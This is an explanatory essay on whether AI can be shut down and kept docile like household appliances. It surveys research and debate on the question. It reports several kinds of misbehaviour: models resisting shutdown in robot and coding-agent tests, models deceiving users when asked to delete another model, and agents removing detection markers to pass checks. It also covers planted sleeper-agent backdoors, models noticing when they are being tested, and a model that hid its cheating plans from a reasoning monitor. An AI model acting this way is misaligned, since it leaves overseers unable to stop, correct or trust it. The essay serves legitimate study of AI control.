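*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, also from Palisade Research, put a language model in control of a robot dog that had to patrol a room containing a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the result is consistent with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but did not eliminate it.

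*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, April 2026) reported a study in which models defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. This doesn't obviously follow from the coffee argument, that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, since a model can usually finish its own task without the other one.

The largest recent test is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which took records of agents partway through programming jobs, inserted a message telling the agent to stop, and recorded its reply. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the message came from its authorised operator. Seven models were each given six kinds of stop message at ten points in each of 150 jobs, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of jobs.

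The researchers also ran a version without the signature check, and another that hid a false stop message in a file the agent was reading, where the right response was to keep working. The table shows the results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a false message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
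| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anyone can unplug a kitchen appliance without doing harm, but an agent that stops for anyone lets strangers interfere with its work. Perez describes one that deleted its files and handed over its administrator's powers to a stranger who had only copied the owner's display name. Much of the apparent resistance in the table may therefore be reasonable doubt about who sent the message. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it couldn't check them, and none when it could.

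In recordings of real programmers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed the signature. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one stop request and then asked for a delay because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. A careful employee might do the same, but Biyani and colleagues count such delays as failures. Their test can't detect an agent that persuades its operator never to send a stop request, and it doesn't cover goals that a model acquired in training.

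### Obstacles that need no resistance

Perez points out that ordinary software carries out an agent's actions, so people can stop the agent by cancelling its passwords, closing its accounts or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were. This is the best reason to think that AI can be unplugged like an appliance. But an agent may have many plugs, which belong to different companies and people. Stopping it also doesn't undo what it has set in motion. If it has already paid for groceries, the order remains, and any tasks it has scheduled on other computers keep running.

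Switching off a model that runs only on its maker's servers can be quick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that an order barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July. The withdrawal was easier than it might have been because the public had had Fable 5 for only three days and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

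An order of this kind wouldn't work on a model whose weights, the numbers that make it up, are free to download. One such model is Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the highest rate of failing to stop in the table. Its roughly 27 billion weights take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If 10,000 people have a copy and 99.9 per cent of them delete it on request, ten copies remain, and any one of them can be used to make thousands more. Owners can still unplug the computers that run their copies, so the obstacle is owners who don't want to stop.

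Dependence on a machine makes it hard to switch off, even when everyone agrees that it is faulty. A refrigerator is harder to switch off than a dishwasher because the food inside begins to spoil within hours. Operators of a chemical plant have to shut it down in a set order rather than cut the power, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. Perez imagines an AI agent that manages a country's electricity and diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of its drinking water. People could stop the agent at once, but the plants would take days to recover. He recommends keeping fallbacks that work without AI. These cost money even while the AI works well, which gives companies a reason to let them lapse.

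Somebody also has to decide to press the button. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and for more than twenty minutes people walked past without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a publicity campaign, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The decision is harder when a machine seems to have a mind. IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* describes a 2007 experiment in which people found it hard to switch off a robot that seemed intelligent, especially when it begged them not to.

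Perez used two language models to classify reports of harm involving AI. According to their classifications, nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop had been possible, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene in cases of deepfakes and fraud but no clear authority to use them, while in cases involving vehicles, robots and agents, the means were usually missing. Of the 40 laws and other governance documents he examined, seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but doesn't specify who may order its use or on what evidence.

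## The argument that AI can be domesticated

The appliance argument holds that makers and buyers can shape AI to be docile because they decide which versions to build and keep. It compares this to the breeding of wolves into dogs over thousands of years, which is why most families can live safely with dogs even though dogs have no off switch. An off switch also matters less for a machine that seldom gives anyone a reason to use it. This is domestication in the breeder's sense, but scholars of household technology also use the word for the way a family fits a new device into its routines.

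### Fitting a machine into the home

The media researcher Roger Silverstone and his colleagues Eric Hirsch and David Morley studied how British families fitted televisions, telephones and computers into home life. *Information and Communication Technologies and the Moral Economy of the Household* (1992) describes four parts of this process: a family acquires the device, finds a place for it, works it into the day, and then shows it to other people or talks about it. For example, a family might put a computer in the living room so that parents can see the screen, and ban its use at dinner.

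Appliances are therefore safe partly because of how households use them. People learn which pans to keep out of the dishwasher and teach their children not to lean on the door. Appliances also change households. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that washing machines reduced drudgery but saved little time, partly because families began to expect cleaner clothes.

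Such habits take months to form, and they stay useful because the dishwasher stays the same. The maker of a tethered product can replace it overnight. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Some users who had built their work around GPT-4o or grown attached to it protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Those users noticed the change at once. A family might not notice if an update made its assistant slightly more likely to spend money without asking, and would go on trusting it as before.

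A household can switch to another assistant, but it has no say in how developers train the next one. Whether AI becomes docile depends mostly on the developers and on which products help them beat their competitors.

### Competition as natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, expects competition to produce unruly machines. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. Natural selection takes place wherever all three hold, including among computer files.

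AI seems to meet these conditions. Developers produce many different models, copy the successful ones onto thousands of computers, and base new models on them. This process can produce a selfish machine even if no company wants one. For instance, a firm that keeps whichever AI sales agent earns the most money may be keeping the one that is best at misleading customers.

Hendrycks adds that natural selection usually makes creatures selfish. Animals mainly help relatives or others that can return the favour, and he doubts that either reason would apply between people and far more capable AI systems. He expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to the most effective agents available, and he thinks these agents will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

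### Why dogs are not selfish

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions leave open who or what does the selecting, and the traits that evolve depend on which ones help an animal reproduce. Dogs meet all three conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because keepers killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

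To make this more exact, Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposed in 2009 that evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees. He describes a population by several features, such as how accurately parents pass on their traits and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Each feature is one dimension of a "Darwinian space", where clear cases of natural selection lie close together and marginal cases lie further away. On the dimensions that matter most to their reply, three populations compare roughly as follows.

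| | Wild wolves | Dogs under a breeder | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where differences come from | mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | the same | mostly changes that engineers plan |
| What decides which are copied | survival and mating | the breeder's choice | developers' choices, then customers' |
| Inheritance | from two parents | from two parents | from earlier models, rivals' ideas and published research |
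| Size of each step | usually small | usually small | sometimes a complete redesign |
| Copying | very accurate, with rare errors | the same | normally exact |

When cells copy DNA, they make at most about one lasting error per ten billion letters, and natural selection needs these errors because nothing new would appear without them. A copied file of model weights is normally identical to the original, so a model that merely copied itself would spread without evolving, as most computer viruses do.

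Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference between AI development and blind natural selection is that people with foresight choose which AI systems to keep. They say Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. In their view, he uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI undergoes natural selection, but he bases his prediction that AI will be selfish on what happens when selection is blind.

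Animals "go feral" when they escape their keepers and breed freely again. Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fear of the AI equivalent, systems that copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

A clever system might also pretend to be docile so that its keepers preserve it. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish system would do this, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. This answers Hendrycks, whose argument is about evolution. But models can acquire unwanted tendencies directly from training, like the ones that learned to exploit a faulty checker. Such a model would have something to hide even without natural selection. Boudry and Friederich don't rule this out,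 but leave it aside because it isn't Darwinian.

They also set aside instrumental convergence, the argument that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Boudry considers it weaker than the evolutionary argument, and writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

### Breeders and ecosystems

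In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the journal PNAS on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the standard for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes.

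Tierra, a computer program from the early 1990s, shows that an ecosystem can produce parasites nobody designed. It contained short pieces of code that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon appeared that used other programs' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. They could not spread to other computers because Tierra ran inside a closed simulation.

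Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving slowly towards an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system picks one agent, uses a language model to produce a changed version, and tests it on programming tasks. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), objects that people are the breeders here because they chose the tasks.

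He is right about who set the standard, but the machine's developers still had trouble applying it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes an attempt to evolve agents that did not falsely report using their tools. One version scored perfectly by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, raises a more general objection to the comparison with animals. Farmers selected for traits such as milk and meat production, which didn't affect their control over the animals' reproduction. AI developers select for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving people and escaping their control. Müller and colleagues also argue that imperfect control makes the problem worse. Antibiotics that kill most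 bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, and incomplete efforts to delete self-copying AI would likewise leave the versions best at avoiding deletion.

In response to the point about intelligence, Boudry argues that developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only output moves, so it can't show what happens when developers select for ability in agents that run commands and use the internet.

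Boudry's reply on open-weight models, which anyone can copy and alter, is stronger. Müller and colleagues had compared these models to an ecosystem because nobody controls the copying. Boudry points out that dogs and crops also had thousands of separate breeders. He thinks a single selfish type is less likely to emerge when so many people want different things. Some people will select models for fraud or hacking, but he would call that human malice, comparable to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive.

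In July, PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's case, *Domesticated, not feral*, alongside *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argue that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, which limits their ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models broke into computers and copied themselves there. This is not yet evolution, they write, but it opens the way to an ecosystem. They want regulation before the evidence is complete because the worst outcome could be the collapse of society.

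In a response on his website, Boudry wrote that precaution also has victims, such as people killed by air pollution because fossil fuels were used instead of nuclear power. He granted that developers judge AI by its behaviour, but argued that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

### What would settle the dispute

Both sides think blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, and both would ban the release of self-copying agents. They disagree about how close such evolution is and how bad it would be. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice, and that defenders will then keep it in check, as they do with computer viruses. He expects that we will need docile AI to hunt down feral AI. Even in this hopeful outcome, AI would need policing that household appliances do not.

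Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, replace the argument over closeness with five things an inspector could look for:

1. The system can create copies or new instances of itself.
2. Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
3. Something changes them, such as the system rewriting its own instructions.
4. Some versions do better than others, whether by a test score, sales or escaping removal.
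5. The system can reach the outside world, for example through a web browser or a rented computer.

A system with all five properties could become a lineage, a line of descent that continues by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had several of them. They passed on messages and files, wrote new code, worked towards a test score and reached the internet. But OpenAI had launched them, so people still controlled their reproduction. Müller and colleagues would be right about the danger if a population of agents started its own successors and the versions best at avoiding deletion survived. It would support Boudry if agents that copy themselves kept dying out or stayed the same from copy to copy.

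Testing the claim about intelligence requires different evidence, on whether models become harder to control as they become more capable. The results so far are mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable public models and cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, which supports Boudry's view. But OpenAI found that its models probed unrelated parts of their environment more often as training went on.

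### Control by ordinary means

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They rely mainly on external safeguards, comparable to fences, leads and licences for dogs, rather than on making AI itself safer, which would be like breeding gentler dogs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they are not predicting small effects.

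They expect AI to keep getting more capable, but distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People can limit how much power a capable system gets. At one extreme, a person approves every action, which is slow and turns into rubber-stamping. At the other, everyone trusts the model's training. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer what lies between, much of which engineers already use:

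- monitors that call in a person when something unusual happens
- circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit
- "least privilege", which means giving a program access only to what its task requires
- actions that people can reverse
- simpler, more reliable programs that check the work of more capable ones.

They think there will be time to install such controls, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

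Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous systems to fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do. For this reason they call catastrophe from misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that researchers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

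Narayanan and Kapoor argue that markets help select for safer products. Waymo, which they describe as the most careful of four companies developing self-driving cars, did best. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, and regulators played a large part in Cruise's failure. Boudry and Friederich make the same argument about aviation and nuclear power, which became safer as they grew. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that markets did not make social media safe, because nobody could easily trace a harm to a particular product. They say regulation must step in when companies can leave others to bear the harm from their accidents.

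The main criticism is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, argues that a change can arrive gradually and still be unlike any before it. It also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI won't be more intelligent in any useful sense than people working with AI. That comparison counts every improvement in the machine as an improvement in the team, even if the person contributes nothing, as eventually happened in chess.

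The Hugging Face attack is a harder test of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which they wrote more than a year earlier. The agents did their damage before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption offered no protection. The paperclip robot example also depends on owners responding to bad behaviour, but OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and let the test continue. Yet the remedies they recommend are largely the ones that were missing, including the monitors that OpenAI had left off.

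### What Narayanan says would change his mind

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worries more about sudden dangers, discuss what evidence would count against his view. He says that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and that safety should not depend on escape being difficult. He would rather let weak models spread so that defences can grow along with them. Cotra doubts that AI can reliably guard against AI, since systems with similar faults might work together.

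In the interview, Narayanan agreed to a test Cotra proposed, in which a general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his view. The test concerns his claim that AI has to learn slowly, in real workplaces, before it is reliable there. An assistant could pass and still be easy to control, although people would then have less time to build the controls he relies on.

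Whether anyone has built such an assistant depends on how reliable it must be. In November 2026 the best AI agent still failed on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Cotra also described a scenario in which AI companies were rapidly letting AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. OpenAI's researchers now delegate far more work to agents than they did in 2025, but handing over research tasks is a smaller step than the one Cotra described.

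By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted that some agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they reviewed Google's report that a team of agents had written an operating system for $916.92. They complained that Google had released neither the code nor the thousands of lines of instructions, but they still thought the report added to the evidence for such agents.

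In the same month, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that their argument about slow adoption does not cover misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They want governments to strengthen society's defences instead of restricting what AI companies can release. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can catch up within months. They warned that governments that neglect these defences may be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

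### How well training for docility works

Breeding for docility can work quickly in animals. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, reports that the tamest class, pups that whimpered for attention and licked people, made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation and 35 per cent of the twentieth.

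AI developers can shape behavior more directly than Belyaev could. He could only choose which foxes to breed, while training adjusts the model itself. But the resulting behavior has to hold in situations that the training didn't include.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) found that good behaviour taught in one setting sometimes carries over to another. The researchers trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The model's misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a very different test, which placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AI behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. A model trained directly on cases like those in the test did better on that test but not in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test score could easily have chosen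 the weaker method.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was less encouraging overall. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since one method can succeed where others often fail. Lindsey was giving a general assessment, not reporting an experiment, but his company has strong reason to want its training to work.

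### Selecting for what breeders can see

Breeders can only select for traits they notice. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, which they had bred for frying quality and which made excellent crisps. They had not checked closely enough for other traits, and they withdrew it a few years later because it contained high levels of a natural poison.

Repeated testing can leave behind the flaws that tests miss. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 versions of a model and discards every version that fails. Of these versions, 900 are sound, 90 have a flaw that the test catches nine times in ten, and 10 have a flaw that it catches only one time in ten.

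| | Sound | Obvious flaw | Hidden flaw | Hidden flaws as a share of all flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| After one round | 900 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 900 | about 1 | about 8 | 90% |

The screening cuts the share of flawed versions from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. But nine-tenths of the remaining flawed versions are ones the test usually misses, so a third round would achieve little and the developer needs a different test.

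In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately created a hidden flaw of this kind by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In some cases, training against examples of misbehaviour taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the flaw better. The researchers planted the flaw themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that such flaws arise naturally.

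Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, whereas a fox can't tell that a hand reaching into its cage is a test. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, correctly noted that their surroundings were simulated. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Looking inside the model could help, much as cattle breeders now use DNA tests alongside milk yields. A model's written reasoning already gives developers a partial view, but they can make it unreliable by selecting models on the basis of that reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its intentions. They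 advised developers against strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, even though that means giving up one way of training it to behave.

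## Designs for AI that remains a tool

Developers who can't count on training to make AI docile could try to build systems that need less docility. They would then be using "AI is an appliance" as design advice. Even if AI is not naturally like a dishwasher, engineers could give it a fixed job, limit what it can do, or avoid giving it aims.

### One job done very well

Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, shows how well an AI built for one task can perform. Its developers published their results in *Nature* in August 2026 and released the model for anyone to use. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that would normally take about a decade. Three days ahead, its error is about 100 kilometres for a storm's position and about 11 knots (20 kilometres an hour) for its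 wind speed. The comparison uses storms from 2023 to 2025, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext Cyclones* describes a model that takes in the current state of the atmosphere, given as temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart. It predicts the same quantities six hours later, plus 16 measurements of any cyclone, such as its central pressure. Software feeds each output back in as the next input, so 60 steps produce a 15-day forecast. Unlike an agent loop, this loop can produce only weather predictions.

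The model can also make many different forecasts from the same starting point. It made 50 at a time in 2025 and makes 1,000 in 2026. If a storm has a 1 in 100 chance of suddenly strengthening, and the forecasts reflect this correctly, the chance that none of 50 forecasts shows it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. With 1,000 forecasts, about ten will show it. In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica.

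Robbins's list of what people should know about a machine is easy to complete for this weather model. Its training data are nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric records and the histories of nearly 5,000 storms, and its function is to forecast weather. Nobody fully understands how it is so accurate on such a coarse grid, but Robbins accepts opaque machines when people know enough to confine them. Meteorologists also check the results. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* explains that they treat every model as guidance because each has its own biases.

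A model that only forecasts hurricanes has the fixed job and boundaries of an appliance, so nobody can use it to draft a lease. This design works because hurricane forecasting has decades of records and a clear measure of success, which few jobs have. A model with a narrow job can still be harmful, as the worries about the protein model ESM3 and biological weapons show.

### Services instead of one agent

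In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed using a large collection of AI services to cover many jobs, instead of building one machine that does them all. Each service would take a request for a limited task and a budget of time and resources, return a product such as a translation or an engineering design, and stop. Some services would help engineers build others, so the collection could eventually do anything people wanted without any single service pursuing a long-term aim.

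Drexler used translation to show that broad knowledge doesn't require broad aims. A good translator may need to know some law, chemistry and celebrity gossip, but the job still ends when the text is translated. If a town wanted a footbridge, one service could propose designs, a second could check them for faults, and the council could choose. Each service would have a definite job, as an appliance does, and would shut down when it finished. Drexler also thought that services with different origins could check one another without colluding.

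In 2019, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, among others, doubted that services would keep unified agents from replacing them. One reason for doubt is that dividing a job can make the result worse. Early translation programs passed text through a chain of separate components, but by the late 2010s single neural networks trained on the whole task had largely replaced them. Another reason is that the services need a coordinator. If a town gives that job to an AI system too, that system pursues the overall goal and is therefore an agent.

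The Hugging Face attack is a partial test of whether separate systems stay separate, since OpenAI had meant its agents to work alone. But nearly all the agents were copies of one model, whereas Drexler had recommended variety, so the attack is stronger evidence against dividing work among copies than against his full proposal.

Many products now combine several models, as Drexler expected. But the "services" in them are often the same general-purpose model with different instructions. A service that translates contracts may also be able to write computer viruses, and only its instructions, its training and the surrounding software prevent it from doing so. Anyone who can edit the instructions can turn it into a different service in a minute.

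### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped pioneer modern AI, wants AI to have broad knowledge but no aims of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and a question-answering part uses them to work out probabilities. Someone might ask whether a new drug is likely to damage the liver and get a probability with an explanation. The system would not order a laboratory test or try to get the drug approved.

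Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. In July 2026 its researchers published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal argument for the safety of the predictor at the centre of the design. The paper traces unwanted goals to two sources. Models trained to continue human writing may pick up human drives, and models rewarded for users' approval learn to influence users. The design tries to remove both sources.

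To deal with the first source, LawZero plans to label the training data so that "somebody claimed X" is a recorded fact, while "X is true" is an unknown whose probability the predictor must estimate. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a headache drug works, and its maker advertises that it does. Makers would say so 95 per cent of the time if their drug worked and 90 per cent of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the drug works is now

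(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21.

The advertisement is almost no evidence that the drug works. Suppose an independent trial then finds that it does. A trial would find this 80 per cent of the time if the drug worked and 5 per cent of the time if it didn't, so the probability that the drug works rises to about 0.81. A predictor trained this way would learn from advertisements how drug makers behave, without learning to imitate their writing.

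The training deals with the second source by comparing the predictor's answers only with a fixed set of data, never rewarding it for what happens after it gives an answer. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting predictor "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in the outcome. They expect it to become safer with more computing power, which should bring its answers closer to the single best set of probabilities that the data support.

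Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To put a limit on that chance, the 2026 paper groups all possible predictors by how well they score in training. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and let *C* be the most by which training could multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

As an illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgements that all fit together. If a plan needed 20 dangerous steps to pass a check, and random errors let through one step in ten, the whole plan would pass once in 10²⁰ tries.

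That calculation assumes the errors are unrelated. A predictor whose data contained nothing about some hazard could miss it at all 20 steps. In 1930, for example, an honest predictor with the chemists' data would probably have rated CFCs as safe. The paper excludes such cases from its guarantee because it measures danger by what the data support, not by what is true.

An AI built this way would have no aims of its own, like an appliance, but it would not have a fixed job, since people could ask it about anything. The design is unfinished, because the paper states what the labelling must achieve but gives no complete method. The paper also does not cover hostile text in a query, or knowledge the model has but can't express in words. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports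 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes AGI as a system with high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at mental work). He proposes a rule about which of these properties a single system may combine. He thinks people can manage systems that lack at least one of the three.

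| High in | Example | What Aguirre advises |
|---|---|---|
| autonomy only | a program that bids in auctions | build it; least worrying |
| generality only | a small language model | build it; least worrying |
| intelligence only | AlphaGo | build it; least worrying |
| generality and intelligence | a system that only answers questions | build it, but work hard to manage the risk |
| all three | AGI | do not build it |

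A system's inputs and outputs depend on which property it lacks. A system without autonomy may accept any question but can only return an answer, while one without generality may act by itself but only at one kind of task. If a system acts by itself, Aguirre wants its maker to guarantee a maximum failure rate and justify the figure, as engineers do for aircraft. He hopes that developers will eventually be able to prove some properties mathematically, such as that a person can always shut the system down.

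Aguirre's proposal thus restores the owner's limits and relies on law to enforce them. Governments would cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, using security features built into the chips. Makers of systems high in all three properties would pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless. Makers who showed that their system was weak, narrow or passive would escape this liability. He would make exceptions for especially dangerous subjects, so an expert virology system might face strict rules even if it was narrow and only answered questions.

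He compares the permitted systems to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. He doesn't claim that the permitted systems would be as safe as a toaster. A chainsaw injures careless people, but training, guards and protective clothing can address the danger.

The three properties are hard to keep apart, a weakness Aguirre acknowledges. Improving one tends to improve the others, and a system that is both general and very capable may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training models to plan poorly, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do, but either would make the product less useful. He also expects caps on computing power to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. In March 2025 he wrote that autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties, but companies now sell coding agents that work for hours on one instruction.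 Enforcing his rule strictly might mean taking products away from people who already use them.

### Loops, buyers and advice

Anyone with access to a general predictor could build an agent around it. A short program could list possible actions, use the predictor to find which one would probably earn the most money, carry out that action and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent people from building such an agent.

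They reply that the goal would then be in ordinary code that people can read, rather than hidden in the model's billions of parameters. In their own design, such code would have to pass a check before acting. The predictor estimates the odds of harm if the system releases an answer or takes an action, and the odds if it does nothing. If the first exceeds the second by more than a set limit, the system does nothing. For example, an action that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 multiplies the odds by about ten, which might be over the limit.

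This helps an owner who wants a safe agent, because it removes one place where an unwanted aim could go unnoticed, but it doesn't protect against an owner who removes the check. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges this and wants good governance alongside the technical design. Narrow systems are less exposed to this problem, because the hurricane model can still only forecast weather even if someone puts it in an agent loop.

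Buyers may not want a tool even if it is safer. Gwern's argument that agents will beat tools on speed and cost applies to all these designs except where a narrow system is the best at its job. Bengio concedes that most leading laboratories still favour agents because of the pressure for quick profits and lower costs. LawZero's answer is to sell a predictor into that market that checks other companies' agents before they act. Customers could then keep their agents, but the predictor would be a safety device for agents instead of a replacement for them.

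Drexler argued that customers mostly want particular results, which services can deliver. Aguirre thinks that tools could supply almost everything people hope to get from AGI. He points out that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. He says nuclear physicists need better instruments more than they need an artificial colleague. He admits that some cures would arrive later this way and considers that a real loss, but he thinks the delay is justified because people can still choose to build AGI after waiting, whereas a disaster may be permanent. His plan depends on governments being willing to impose liability and caps, which would make the riskiest agents expensive or illegal whether or not buyers agree with him.

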